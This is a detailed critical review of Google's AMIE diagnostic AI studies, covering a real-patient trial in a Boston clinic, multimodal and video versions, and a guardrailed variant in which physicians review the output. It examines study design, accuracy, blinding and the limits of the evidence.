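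The trial's design favoured agreement with guidelines. The case writers started from particular documents, AMIE had those documents in its library and was told to cite them, and the specialists then rated agreement and citations. AMIE's score of 100% for citing a guideline to support treatment is therefore partly a measure of whether it followed instructions. The physicians had the same library, but few people would read six documents of 30 to 50 pages after every chat. AMIE's ability to do so is an advantage, but it would be smaller for a patient whose condition the library did not cover.

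This circularity can't fully explain the results, because the specialists also judged AMIE's plans more appropriate overall. They may have given weight to the guidelines in that judgement too, but as experts in the field they could recognise a poor treatment without them.

The sample cases also show that agreement with the guidelines can be a poor measure of a plan's quality. Some of AMIE's advice for the arthritis patient was not in the guidelines but was reasonable. For a patient with coeliac disease, AMIE ordered a stool test for fat that the guidelines did not mention and that doctors may not consider routine. The pheochromocytoma plan cited the right page five times but missed part of that page's advice.

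Guidelines also differ between countries. A referee asked whether it was fair to judge physicians from Canada and India by British documents. The researchers replied that the physicians had access to the documents throughout, but acknowledged that the physicians may not have known them well from practice. The physicians chose applicable guidelines about as often as AMIE did, so finding the right document was not their main problem. They may still have prescribed what they would at home. In the arthritis case, the physician named Canadian guidelines as an alternative and wrote, "All are similar." This may be true for arthritis, but drug choices and access to tests can vary a good deal between countries.

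The researchers suggest that a clinic could replace the British documents with World Health Organization ones. The software makes this easy, but the researchers did not test whether AMIE's plans would remain as good. A fairer comparison would let physicians use their own country's guidelines and give AMIE the same ones.

Patients with several diseases are harder to treat, because a treatment for one disease may worsen another. AMIE can read several guidelines together, and in one example from the preprint it considered whether a patient's beta blockers, a type of heart drug, might worsen his lung disease. But reading two guidelines does not determine which should take priority when they conflict. Half the cases in the trial had added difficulty, and many of these involved several diseases, but the paper does not report their results separately.

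AMIE's reasoning could also contain mistakes that did not appear in the final plan. While planning care for a patient with depression, it proposed teaching them the symptoms of heart attack and stroke, which were irrelevant to the case, but the final plan omitted this. A referee asked how often such errors occurred, but the researchers have not measured this. They suggest adding another agent to criticise the reasoning and check the citations. They also say that AMIE is not ready for clinical care.

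## AMIE with real patients in a Boston clinic

The patients in AMIE's earlier trials were actors, so a missed question could not harm them. Between April and November 2025, AMIE interviewed 100 people who had booked urgent appointments at a primary care clinic in Boston. Brodeur and colleagues at Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center released the results as a preprint in March 2026, and *The Lancet* published the study in October. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis for nine in ten patients, and the physicians who watched the chats never had to stop one. But the study had no comparison group, and the clinicians who treated the patients could read AMIE's list before making their own diagnosis. The study is good evidence that AMIE can interview real patients under close supervision, but it can't show whether those interviews improve care.

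### What happened to each patient

The clinic, Healthcare Associates, has about 40,000 patients. Up to five days before the appointment, the patient typed to AMIE from their own computer while sharing the screen on a video call. A physician watched the whole chat with camera and microphone off, and had instructions to interrupt it for any of four reasons:

- an immediate risk that the patient would harm themselves or somebody else
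- serious distress over the chat
- a potential for clinical harm, in the physician's judgement
- a request from the patient to stop

After the chat, the physician spoke to the patient, answered questions and corrected any mistakes AMIE had made. Staff then sent the transcript, a summary and AMIE's list of possible diagnoses to the primary care provider (PCP) who would see the patient. Of the 100 patients, 62 had appointments with attending (fully qualified) physicians, 26 with residents and 12 with nurse practitioners. AMIE also wrote a management plan for each patient, but neither the patient nor the PCP saw it.

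Eight weeks after the visit, three internists (specialists in adult medicine) read the patient's chart, including later test results and specialists' notes, and chose the most reasonable final diagnosis. They did not see AMIE's list.

### Five phases of a conversation

This version of AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro without medical fine-tuning. The developers instead wrote separate instructions for each phase of the conversation. AMIE still kept notes throughout the chat, including a working differential diagnosis and the information it lacked.

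An invented patient with a cough shows what each phase is for:

1. Intake. AMIE establishes rapport, asks for basic details such as age, and finds out the main complaint, which is a dry cough that has lasted three weeks.
2. History taking. AMIE chooses its questions according to the diseases it suspects and the gaps in its notes. It learns that the patient has no fever, doesn't smoke and recently started taking lisinopril for high blood pressure.
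3. Diagnostic validation. AMIE tries to separate the leading explanations. Lisinopril is a known cause of dry cough, but a cough can also linger after a cold, so AMIE asks whether the patient had one. It then summarises what it has understood and invites corrections.
4. Assessment. AMIE presents possible diagnoses, and next steps if the patient wants them, as matters to discuss with the PCP.
5. Wrap-up. AMIE checks that the patient has understood and answers questions until the patient ends the chat. It can still revise its assessment if something new comes up.

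The summary in the third phase can catch errors that the first AMIE's self-review could not. If a patient types that they started a pill two months ago but meant two weeks, comparing a draft reply with the conversation won't reveal the mistake, but the patient may notice it when AMIE repeats it. The summary helps less when AMIE never asked about the pill, because a patient who doesn't know that a pill can cause a cough has no reason to point out that the summary omits it.

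Brodeur and colleagues don't describe a guideline library for this version of AMIE, though the version that planned care over several visits had one. This version apparently relied on what Gemini had learned in training, so the study tested a general model with good instructions more than a guideline-driven system.

After 50 encounters, AMIE had become too slow because the research servers lacked computing power, so the team switched to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash, expecting little loss of quality. The main results combine the encounters before and after the switch. Comparing the two models would tell us little, because with about 50 patients per model, a gap of 15 percentage points in top-3 accuracy could easily be chance.

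### Who took part

Patients had to be adults who were already registered with the clinic, spoke English as their primary language, and had a single main complaint. They also needed a laptop or desktop computer, because the supervising physician had to see their screen. The hospital's ethics rules excluded patients with a known pregnancy, and the researchers excluded mental health complaints because nobody had tested AMIE on them. The clinic's triage staff had already decided that none of the patients needed emergency care.

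| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Urgent care visits scheduled during the study | 1,452 |
| Eligible patients who agreed by phone | 140 |
| Signed the consent form and started a session | 114 |
| Finished the chat | 100 |
| Also attended the visit, and entered the analysis | 98 |

Most of the drop in numbers came before patients agreed to take part, because they were ineligible, refused or were not reached. Because recruitment was slow, the researchers raised the payment for chatting with AMIE from $25 to $50. Of the 14 patients who started a session but did not finish, seven had technical problems or departed from the protocol, and five ran into system failures. Of the remaining two, one turned out to have a pregnancy-related concern and the other a mental health concern.

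Those last two patients had booked their appointments for other reasons, and what they really wanted to discuss emerged only in the chat. They were only two of 114, but they show that screening by the booked complaint doesn't keep out every patient with an excluded condition. If a clinic used AMIE routinely, AMIE would regularly encounter such patients and have to recognise them without a researcher to end the session.

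Brodeur and colleagues argue that their sample was younger than the clinic's urgent care patients but otherwise largely resembled them. That seems right for sex and race, but the age gap was large. People over 60 made more than half of all urgent care visits during the study, while 51% of participants were under 50. The supervising physicians noticed that older patients' chats took longer because they typed slowly and tended to have more illnesses and take more medicines. Just over half of the participants also said they were extremely confident filling in medical forms. The study therefore included fewer of the patients who are hardest to interview by text.

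### No safety stops, but some corrections

None of the 100 chats met any of the four criteria for stopping. This is reassuring, but 100 chats are too few to rule out rare problems. If the true rate were about 3%, there would still be roughly a one in twenty chance of seeing no stops in 100 chats. At that rate, one chat for each of the clinic's 1,452 urgent visits would lead to about 44 stops.

The supervising physicians helped three times without stopping the chat, according to the preprint. One physician asked about further symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient did not have. Another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE when it said a patient's operation was in the future, though the date had already passed.

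AMIE may have made the mistake about the date because Gemini 2.5 Pro's training data ended in January 2025 and the study began in April. Giving the model the current date would probably fix this. The other two remarks are more worrying, even though neither patient was harmed as a result, because a careful interviewer should cover both the symptoms of a dangerous condition and the signs that should send someone to hospital. A supervisor filled both gaps. Without a supervisor, the patients would have waited up to five days for someone else to fill them.

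Press reports of the *Lancet* version give a higher count. According to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, AMIE hallucinated in one conversation and clinical information was added in five. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians corrected or added to "as many as six" chats, which leaves open whether the hallucination was in one of the five. The hallucination is probably the operation date. If so, the earlier version counted two chats that needed extra clinical information and the *Lancet* version counted five, perhaps because it included smaller additions. Six is the safer figure to plan with, and would mean that physicians corrected or added something in about one chat in seventeen.

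At least one problem appeared only after the chat. Hits Radio reports that a PCP rated one conversation "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed cancer as a possible diagnosis, which made the patient anxious. The safety protocol included serious distress as a reason to stop, but the physician could notice only distress that the patient showed during the chat. A patient can finish a chat politely and then worry about cancer for several days before the appointment. AMIE may still have been right to list cancer, since doctors also have to mention frightening possibilities. But a doctor in the room can usually explain how unlikely such a diagnosis is and arrange a test to rule it out.

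The study can't show how AMIE handles an emergency, because no patient needed emergency care. Patients also knew a physician was watching. Brodeur and colleagues think this probably discouraged them from challenging AMIE with things they had read online. Such challenges can make a language model's advice less safe.

### How often AMIE had the right diagnosis

The final diagnosis was first on AMIE's list for 55 of the 98 patients (56%), in the first three for 73 (75%), and in the first seven for 88 (90%). A match had to be exact or very close, a stricter rule than in the first patient-actor trial. With 98 patients, the true share with the right diagnosis in first place could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 66%.

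These are good results for a system that could not examine anyone, order a test or open a medical record, but they depend on a reference diagnosis that AMIE may have influenced. The PCP could read AMIE's list before the visit and then wrote a diagnosis in the chart, which the internists used to decide what the patient had.

Suppose AMIE ranks lisinopril first among the possible causes of the patient's cough. The PCP finds this plausible, records it as the diagnosis and switches the patient to another drug. The cough goes away, as it might have done anyway if a cold had caused it. Eight weeks later, the internists see the recorded diagnosis and have no reason to doubt it, so they count AMIE's answer as correct, though nobody can check whether it was.

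A final diagnosis is much less likely to reflect AMIE's suggestions if a diagnostic test confirmed it. Of the 98 patients, 46 had a diagnosis confirmed by a laboratory test, scan or similar investigation. The other 52 had a presumptive diagnosis, which a clinician made without such a test. AMIE's accuracy was high in both groups and somewhat higher in the presumptive one. This could be because PCPs sometimes adopted AMIE's suggestions, or because the untested patients had easier, self-limiting problems. The difference was not significant, so it is weak evidence for either explanation.

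PCPs' influence on the reference diagnoses could also have lowered AMIE's measured accuracy. If AMIE correctly suspected the lisinopril but the PCP blamed a cold, AMIE's first choice would look wrong when compared with the chart.

One could check for this by comparing AMIE's accuracy when the PCP had read the transcript with its accuracy when the PCP hadn't. The comparison would be very rough, because PCPs reported having no chance to read the transcript in only 16 surveys. A better design would have the PCP write down a diagnosis before opening AMIE's list, although the list would then be less useful for preparing the visit.

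The scoring also relied on the judgement of two physicians, who decided whether each of AMIE's lists contained the final diagnosis. Both had been on the three-person panel that chose those diagnoses. They worked separately before settling their disagreements, but they had to see AMIE's lists to grade them, and both co-wrote the study. An outside panel could regrade the 98 lists fairly easily.

### Comparing AMIE with the PCPs

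Eight other physicians, also among the study's authors, rated AMIE's diagnoses and plans against the PCPs'. Three of them rated each case. They found no significant difference in the quality of the differential diagnosis (p = 0.6) or in how appropriate (p = 0.1) or safe (p = 1.0) the plans were. The PCPs' plans were significantly more practical (p = 0.003) and cost-effective (p = 0.004).

In the patient-actor trial, AMIE made better diagnoses than the physicians, but those physicians had to type to people they could not see. The Boston PCPs worked as they normally do, and could examine the patient, hear their voice and look up their records. They could also read AMIE's interview, so the study compared AMIE alone with a PCP who had AMIE's help. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that this favoured the PCPs.

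The same arrangement makes AMIE and the PCPs more likely to be rated "similar". If a PCP accepts AMIE's leading diagnosis, raters will naturally judge the two lists about equally good, whether the diagnosis is right or wrong. The similarity therefore doesn't independently confirm that AMIE reasons as well as a PCP.

Given the p-values, the plans may also differ more than the word "similar" suggests. Brodeur and colleagues corrected for asking five questions by multiplying each p-value by five, up to a maximum of 1. If the published figures already include this correction, as the 1.0 for safety suggests, the uncorrected p-value for appropriateness was about 0.02. The correction is reasonable, but a result this close to significance in 98 patients is a poor basis for concluding that the plans were equally appropriate.

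To hide which output came from AMIE, the researchers cut the longer list of diagnoses in each case to the length of the shorter one. AMIE usually wrote the longer list, so this removed the advantage in top-k accuracy that long lists had given it with the actors. It also hid any padding at the end of the longer list. Gemini 2.5 Pro then rewrote all the management plans in one format, and the researchers checked 270 outputs for changes in meaning.

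The raters could still often tell the two apart. They guessed in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, so when they guessed, they were right about 70% of the time (59 divided by 84). Brodeur and colleagues treat the 59% as a sign that the blinding worked, since it is not far above 50%, but it is a share of all cases, including those with no guess. The blinding therefore only partly worked, and a rater with strong feelings about AI could have favoured or penalised AMIE.

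Brodeur and colleagues attribute AMIE's less practical plans mostly to its lack of information. A PCP may be able to drop pneumonia from the list of possible diagnoses by listening to the patient's chest, while AMIE has to keep it and propose an X-ray. This explanation is plausible, and a stronger language model would not solve the problem, because it could not listen to the chest either. Access to the patient's records might help more, since a normal X-ray from last week may make another unnecessary.

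But AMIE may also recommend too many tests. The patient-actor trial had included too few healthy patients to reveal this. Many urgent care complaints get better without treatment, so testing each one thoroughly wastes money and patients' time. The Boston ratings are the first sign from a real clinic that this could be a problem for AMIE. The study doesn't show whether a lack of information or a habit of over-testing explains the ratings, but giving AMIE the PCP's examination findings and asking for a new plan would help distinguish them.

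### Confidence rose whether or not AMIE was right

AMIE writes a working list of diagnoses between messages, so Brodeur and colleagues could follow its reasoning through each chat. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract the list and the probability of each disease at every turn, and then to compare the list with the final diagnosis.

AMIE's uncertainty fell by a similar amount over the conversation whether its final list of diagnoses was right or wrong. Neither its confidence nor the entropy of its list was associated with better accuracy. Ask Patients with Patience had shown a similar disconnect between certainty and accuracy, but with simulated patients and a much weaker model.

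For example, suppose the cough is caused by acid reflux, which can produce a cough without heartburn, and AMIE has not put reflux on its list. The patient says they have no fever, which makes infection less likely. They also haven't had a cold, so that explanation becomes less likely too. Each answer is true and AMIE draws a sensible conclusion from it, but all the probability moves to lisinopril because no other explanation remains on the list. The entropy falls just as it would if lisinopril were the cause.

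AMIE's accuracy at the first turn was much higher in conversations that ended with a correct list than in those that ended with a wrong one, and it improved during the chat only in the correct group. Brodeur and colleagues compare this to premature closure in doctors. The comparison is reasonable, but part of the pattern follows from how they sorted the conversations. If AMIE starts with a wrong list and finds the right diagnosis halfway through, the conversation goes in the correct group. The wrong group contains only conversations in which AMIE never found the right diagnosis or found it and later dropped it, so that group could hardly show much improvement.

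By the physicians' count, AMIE's list missed the diagnosis in only ten of 98 cases, so a moderate difference between those cases and the rest in how fast AMIE's uncertainty fell could have gone undetected. Still, doctors would need a much clearer difference to rely on it as a warning sign.

The finding matters for the third phase of the conversation, when AMIE is supposed to become more confident before giving an assessment. Higher confidence is a poor reason to stop asking questions if it rises just as much when the list is wrong. PCPs also can't use AMIE's confidence to decide which transcripts to review more closely. Instead, a second model could read the transcript without AMIE's list and propose its own. Disagreement between the two lists might be a better warning than either model's confidence, although models with similar training could easily miss the same disease.

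Brodeur and colleagues conclude that showing doctors a model's reasoning is unlikely to improve their diagnoses. The study didn't test this, because no PCP saw the reasoning. The confidence figures probably wouldn't help, but AMIE's notes also list what information is still missing, which a PCP about to see the patient might find useful.

### What patients and clinicians thought of it

Patients completed a questionnaire on their general attitude to AI before the chat, after it and after seeing the PCP. Their attitudes improved significantly after the chat (p < 0.001) and stayed at the higher level after the PCP visit. Attitudes improved on both parts of the questionnaire, which covered how useful AI seems and worries about it.

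The second questionnaire also came after the conversation with the supervising physician. Patients may feel better about AI partly because a doctor has just given them undivided attention and corrected or confirmed what the AI wrote. They would not have this conversation if a clinic used AMIE without live supervision.

Patients were less positive about trusting AMIE itself. Fewer than half agreed that it would keep their information confidential, or that it seemed honest and trustworthy, although most would be happy to use it again. On these points AMIE did consistently worse than it had with patient-actors. This makes sense, because the Boston patients were typing about their own health while a doctor they couldn't see watched their screen, whereas the actors risked no privacy by describing invented illnesses.

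The physicians who rated the chats scored AMIE higher than patients did on all four measures that both groups rated: addressing concerns, understanding them, empathy and looking after the patient's welfare. Patients also rated AMIE lower than the actors had. For empathy at least, a patient's own rating should count for more than a physician's impression of a transcript, so the ratings from actors and specialists probably made AMIE seem somewhat more empathetic than real patients find it.

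The physicians were also pleased with AMIE's history taking. They rated its questions about family history unfavourably in four cases, about past illnesses in two and about medicines in one. In 43 of the 98 cases, they judged it acceptable that AMIE had left out family history, so the few unfavourable ratings don't show that it took a full family history from nearly everyone. A good interviewer should leave out questions that don't matter, such as family history for a sprained ankle.

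Twenty patients gave longer interviews. They often described AMIE as empathetic and easy to understand, and liked being able to organise their thoughts before a short appointment. They worried about privacy and about how AMIE would handle complex or high-risk problems.

PCPs returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits, but for 16 of these they had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary. Of the remaining 44 visits, PCPs found AMIE's material helpful in preparing for 33 (75%) and somewhat unhelpful for four. PCPs therefore reported that AMIE was helpful for about a third of all visits. They may have been equally positive about the visits without surveys, but busy PCPs who never opened the transcript were probably less likely to fill in a form about it.

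In 25 of the 44 surveys (57%), the PCP thought the chat had definitely or probably changed what they did during the visit. The change could have been for better or worse. A PCP might ask about a symptom they would otherwise have missed, or might stick too closely to AMIE's first diagnosis, a risk that some of the supervising physicians raised.

The ten PCPs with the most patients in the study also gave interviews. They compared AMIE's notes to those of a third-year medical student. They reported that they could spend less of the visit collecting facts and more checking them and discussing treatment. Some found the process inefficient because the transcript arrived outside their usual preparation time and they had to review the same patient more than once.

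Google's announcements emphasise these benefits. In March, Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) wrote in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* of AI "giving physicians back time with their patients". Schaekermann (2026) announced the journal version on 8 October in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. The interviews give some support to the claim about relationships, but the interviewees were volunteers who knew what the study was about. The study itself used more of doctors' time than ordinary visits would have, because a physician watched every chat from start to finish and then talked to the patient.

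Without a comparison group, the study can't show whether AMIE shortened visits, reduced the number of tests or led to more correct diagnoses. Hits Radio quotes the *Lancet* version as saying that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management". Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of Britain's Royal College of GPs, told the station that the health service needs larger, independent studies that compare such tools with current care. Alphabet funded this study. A randomised trial at the same clinic could give half the patients a chat with AMIE and the other half an ordinary appointment, then count the tests, return visits and missed diagnoses in each group.

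## What happens in settings the systems were not built for

Training is one of several ways developers fit a questioning system to a setting. The training cases determine which diseases and kinds of patient the model has seen. The prompts set how long its messages should be and when it should stop asking questions. The channel limits what a patient can convey, the time limit restricts how much, and the scoring form determines which parts of the result people notice. The first AMIE was trained on simulated patients who answered honestly by text, always had a disease and stayed until they had a diagnosis. The actors who later tested it behaved in much the same way.

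A good score under these conditions may not carry over to a patient who writes in broken English, points to a sore knee on camera, or closes the chat without understanding the answer. Since the first trial, Google's researchers have tested AMIE with images, on live video, and under a rule against giving advice, rebuilding part of it each time. Another study simulated patients who struggle with English, and a large trial had members of the public use general chatbots.

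### Patients with limited English

Tu and colleagues had language models play patients with different personalities and habits, and AMIE interviewed them. Its diagnoses stayed accurate with most of the personalities but were worse for patients with low English literacy. They call this a "significant difficulty" and report the size of the drop only in a supplementary figure.

There are at least two plausible causes. Patients may have told AMIE less or used words it misread, or they may have misunderstood its questions. The second is easy to imagine because AMIE's messages were much longer than the physicians'. Shorter, plainer questions would help only if patients misunderstood the questions. Counting how many facts from each patient's written profile came out in the chat would be a first step in telling these causes apart.

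The simulation may also understate the problem. A real patient with poor English may leave out a symptom because they don't know the word for it, while a language model playing that patient can misspell many words and still mention the right symptoms in a sensible order.

AMIE could also have learned from its training data to talk differently to patients depending on their race and health literacy. Tu and colleagues cite research showing that physicians do this, and they acknowledge that a model trained on real visits might copy it. The researchers could not easily check for this, because removing patients' identities from the transcripts had also removed much of the information about their backgrounds.

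Nobody seems to have rebuilt AMIE for these patients. A later version passed a robustness test in which its developers varied the simulated patients' personalities, demographic details and wording, but not their literacy, the one trait already known to cause problems. The Boston study included only patients whose primary language was English. The only evidence on how AMIE would perform in a clinic with many recent immigrants is therefore one simulation, and its results were discouraging.

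### Photos, heart tracings and blood tests

A photo can show a rash more clearly than a patient's description. *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (Saab, Freyberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of AMIE that can ask for a photo and interpret it. This version can also read ECGs (tracings of the heart's electrical activity) and clinical documents such as blood test results.

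This version runs on Gemini 2.0 Flash without medical fine-tuning. The software takes the model through three phases: the history, the diagnosis and plan, and the patient's remaining questions. During the history, AMIE keeps a list of what it doesn't yet know and asks questions to fill the gaps. In one published example, a woman says she has itchy red spots that form a line on her skin and that her husband has started itching too. AMIE lists the missing picture as a gap, asks for one, and then asks whether the husband has a similar rash.

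Scabies was already first on AMIE's list of possible diagnoses before the photo arrived, so the photo only confirmed what the patient's description had suggested. In another example, a patient with fatigue and weight gain sent her blood results with her first message, but several turns later AMIE's notes still wrongly listed thyroid tests as missing. AMIE discussed the results only after she asked what they meant.

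Saab and colleagues tested this version much as Tu and colleagues had tested the first. Actors played each of 105 cases twice by chat, once with AMIE and once with one of 19 primary care physicians, and three specialists rated each consultation. The skin photos and ECGs came from public collections. The researchers chose ambiguous ones and wrote a history to go with each, so that neither the picture nor the history would be enough alone. Because the histories were written to fit the pictures, they are plausible but may not match what the person in the photo really had.

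The specialists rated AMIE higher on seven of nine measures of handling images and documents, and on 29 of 32 other measures. AMIE's lists of diagnoses were also more accurate overall (p < 0.001). Within individual case types, though, its lead in accuracy was statistically significant only for clinical documents. These are mostly text, so AMIE's lead was clearest on the new material most similar to the text it was built to handle. The other leads may also be real but too small to detect with 105 cases split among three types.

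In simulated consultations, results depended on the type of material. The table gives the percentage of consultations in which the correct diagnosis was ranked first, as judged by another copy of Gemini. The plain model had instructions for each type of material but not the three phases.

| Material | Plain Gemini 2.0 Flash | AMIE |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical documents | 89 | 98 |
| Skin photos, Brazilian collection (PAD-UFES-20) | 75 | 84 |
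| Skin photos, American collection (SCIN) | 49 | 54 |
| ECGs | 20 | 28 |

The three phases added a useful five to nine points everywhere, but AMIE's accuracy ranged from 98% to 28% depending on what the patient sent. The ECG test was unusually hard because AMIE was given only a picture of the tracing and had to match a very specific label. Still, a patient who sends an ECG has no easy way of knowing that AMIE reads blood tests much better.

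The researchers also tried fine-tuning Gemini on simulated consultations and on sets of questions about images and documents. This significantly improved diagnosis from ECGs but not from skin photos or documents. The effect on plans of care is unclear because the paper's text reports worse plans for skin and ECG cases, while the caption beneath the results reports better plans for ECGs. Saab and colleagues decided fine-tuning was not worth it and kept the general model.

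### From typing to live video

On 11 August, Palepu (2026) announced in *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities* that AMIE could now talk to simulated patients on a video call. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and the trial.

Speech leaves no time for AMIE's old routine of planning, drafting and revising each reply. An earlier Google system for audio and video took 21 seconds on average to answer, long enough for most people to think the call had dropped. The new version answers in under three seconds because it divides the work among three agents, built on Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro:

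- The Talker speaks with the patient. It sees only the last five seconds of video, but it can read the other two agents' notes.
- The Planner updates the differential diagnosis and the list of things to ask or do, at most once every ten seconds.
- The Perception agent watches a longer stretch of video and records every sign it notices, so a cough in the first minute is still in the notes at the end.

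In the trial, 15 actors acted out 100 cases with AMIE by video, with AMIE by text, and with one of ten primary care physicians by video. The physicians could see and hear the patient, which they are much more used to than text chat. They had to keep their cameras off because AMIE has no face, which may have made it harder to build rapport. Twenty other primary care physicians judged the results, which addresses a referee's complaint that specialists were the wrong people to judge family doctors in the first trial.

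Each case had its own 20-point checklist, which measures thoroughness more exactly than general impressions do. The table gives the percentage of points earned.

| Part of the checklist | AMIE, video | AMIE, text | Physicians, video |
|---|---|---|---|
| History taking | 86 | 85 | 78 |
| Observation and examination | 74 | 41 | 47 |
| Reasoning and diagnosis | 90 | 87 | 76 |
| Treatment plan | 79 | 78 | 67 |
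| Communication | 85 | 80 | 68 |
| Overall | 83 | 75 | 68 |

AMIE's lead over the physicians on video was significant in every row. Calls with AMIE and with the physicians both lasted roughly nine minutes, so extra time does not explain the lead. The actors thought AMIE was better at assessing and explaining their condition. They slightly preferred the physicians for building rapport, though that difference could be due to chance.

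Observation and examination had a large effect on the totals. They are worth four of the 20 points in the one checklist that Nagda and colleagues publish, and the overall scores in the table fit that weighting. With that weighting, they would account for about five points of AMIE's 15-point lead over the physicians and nearly seven of the eight points that AMIE gained from video.

The medical importance of these points is less clear. AMIE often asked patients to press on their abdomen or move a joint, while the physicians mostly relied on questions. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows yet whether such examinations are worth the patient's time. In the published case, the patient has an inflamed stomach from taking ibuprofen, and one point is for noting that she is not in severe distress. A physician who sees this but doesn't mention it could easily lose the point.

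AMIE ranked the correct diagnosis first in 91% of cases by video and 90% by text, compared with 77% for the physicians. But text was enough to solve most of these cases, so they were a weak test of what video adds to diagnosis.

### What typing cost the physicians

The physicians in AMIE's earlier studies may have done badly because they had to type. A small pilot before the video trial provides some evidence on this. AMIE and the physicians each handled 20 cases by text, by voice alone and by video. Gemini scored the transcripts and the forms against the checklists, and the table again gives percentages.

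| | Text | Voice | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE, history taking | 78.3 | 78.3 | 81.7 |
| Physicians, history taking | 57.5 | 77.5 | 72.5 |
| AMIE, reasoning and diagnosis | 92.5 | 90.0 | 97.5 |
| Physicians, reasoning and diagnosis | 75.0 | 80.0 | 76.2 |
| AMIE, overall | 72.4 | 73.7 | 79.7 |
| Physicians, overall | 55.6 | 66.7 | 68.9 |

The physicians' history taking improved by 20 points when they could speak, while AMIE's did not change. The two did practically equally well by voice. If this holds up, nearly all of AMIE's advantage in history taking in text chats like those of the first trial comes from physicians having to type.

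AMIE's advantage in diagnosis, however, persisted in all three channels. This fits the transcript swap in the first trial, which also suggested that AMIE's strength is interpreting a history more than taking one.

There were only twenty cases, and the margins of error on the history-taking scores are about 7 to 13 points either way. A Gemini judge may also favour a system built on Gemini. In the larger trial, which used human judges, AMIE led in history taking by video, 86% to 78%. So speaking seems to remove a good part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

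### Signs that no actor can show

The 100 cases included only signs that actors can perform convincingly, such as wincing or limping, which excluded signs like rashes. To test AMIE on a wider range, the researchers made 500 short clips, some of colleagues acting and others taken from online videos of real patients.

The full system scored 59% on these clips, and the Talker alone scored 42%. AMIE did well on pain behaviour (88%) but badly on tremor (24%) and the patient's mood (29%). It scored 3% on nystagmus, a rapid involuntary flicker of the eyes. Doctors look for nystagmus in dizzy patients because its pattern helps them tell a harmless inner-ear problem from a stroke. A dizzy patient on a video call might reasonably assume that AMIE would notice it.

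AMIE also sometimes failed to act on visual information or missed something obvious. One judge noted that it missed a patient moving the left knee instead of the right. AMIE responds only after the patient stops speaking, so it can't interrupt a patient who is doing an examination wrongly.

Nagda and colleagues call AMIE's performance "expert-level". This fairly describes its scores on these 100 cases, but the clips show that it would not hold for every patient a doctor sees by video. The researchers also had trouble recruiting older actors, so the trial provides little evidence about frail patients with several illnesses. They hope video will help people who struggle to write, and it may well do so, but they have not tested this because all of their patients were professional actors.

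### Taking the history and leaving the advice to a physician

In most countries, only a licensed professional may give a patient a diagnosis or a treatment plan. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMIE to this restriction. The adapted version, g-AMIE (the "g" is for guardrails), interviews the patient but gives no individual medical advice. A physician later reads the results and decides what to tell the patient.

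If a patient felt dizzy after starting a new blood pressure pill and asked whether the pill was to blame, the first AMIE would have answered. In g-AMIE, a separate guardrail agent checks every message before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain advice, up to three times. After the chat, another agent writes a note for the physician with the patient's account, any measurements, an assessment and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. The physician can edit both, then send the message or arrange a follow-up.

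The rule covers any recommendation tailored to the patient, including tests and referrals, so it could delay urgent advice. The trial did not measure this effect. In the chest pain case from the first trial, the best thing AMIE did was tell the patient to get examined immediately. Read literally, the new rule would make her wait for that advice until a physician opened the file. A clinic would presumably need an exception for emergencies.

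Actors played patients in 60 cases with g-AMIE and with two groups of clinicians working under the same rule. One group had 20 early-career primary care physicians, and the other had ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the notes without knowing their source, and independent physicians rated the results.

| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Primary care physicians |
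|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Correct diagnosis listed first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

g-AMIE also asked about more of the warning signs that examiners considered important for each case, 64% against 40% and 52% in the two groups of clinicians. That is a clear lead, but it means that g-AMIE missed about a third of them.

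### Did the clinicians get a fair comparison?

g-AMIE and the clinicians worked under the same rule, but only g-AMIE had been built for it. Its developers had refined the guardrail agent's instructions using earlier chats in which medical students had marked every piece of advice. The clinicians were given written instructions, but nobody else checked their messages. They also had to type their messages, then write a formal note and a letter to the patient themselves.

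The rule requires physicians to hold back answers they routinely give in practice. They broke it in 28% of their chats, nearly three times as often as g-AMIE. Following the rule must have taken some of their attention, which may have left less for deciding what to ask next.

Surprisingly, the nurse practitioners and physician assistants made better diagnoses than the physicians, who have had longer medical training. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that the former group may be more used to this kind of restricted interview. That group also had more years of practice, but this seems the weaker explanation, because its more experienced members did not score significantly better than the others. If familiarity with the format can outweigh longer training, the trial partly measured familiarity, and g-AMIE had more of it than either group of clinicians.

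The comparison is a fair test of who would do this newly invented job best if it started tomorrow, but a poor measure of how well clinicians take a history. Vedadi and colleagues write that the study "likely underestimates clinicians' capabilities". A better trial would add a group of physicians who consult in their usual way, and another who have practised under the rule for a few weeks.

Physician review also improved quality less than one might hope. In 93% of g-AMIE's cases, the reviewer's edits did not improve the diagnoses, and in 22% they made them worse. The independent physicians approved of the reviewer's final decision in only half of g-AMIE's cases. Review still has legal value because a licensed person takes responsibility. It also took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation in the first trial. But a clinic would need better evidence that review catches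 g-AMIE's mistakes before relying on it for that purpose.

### Members of the public with a general chatbot

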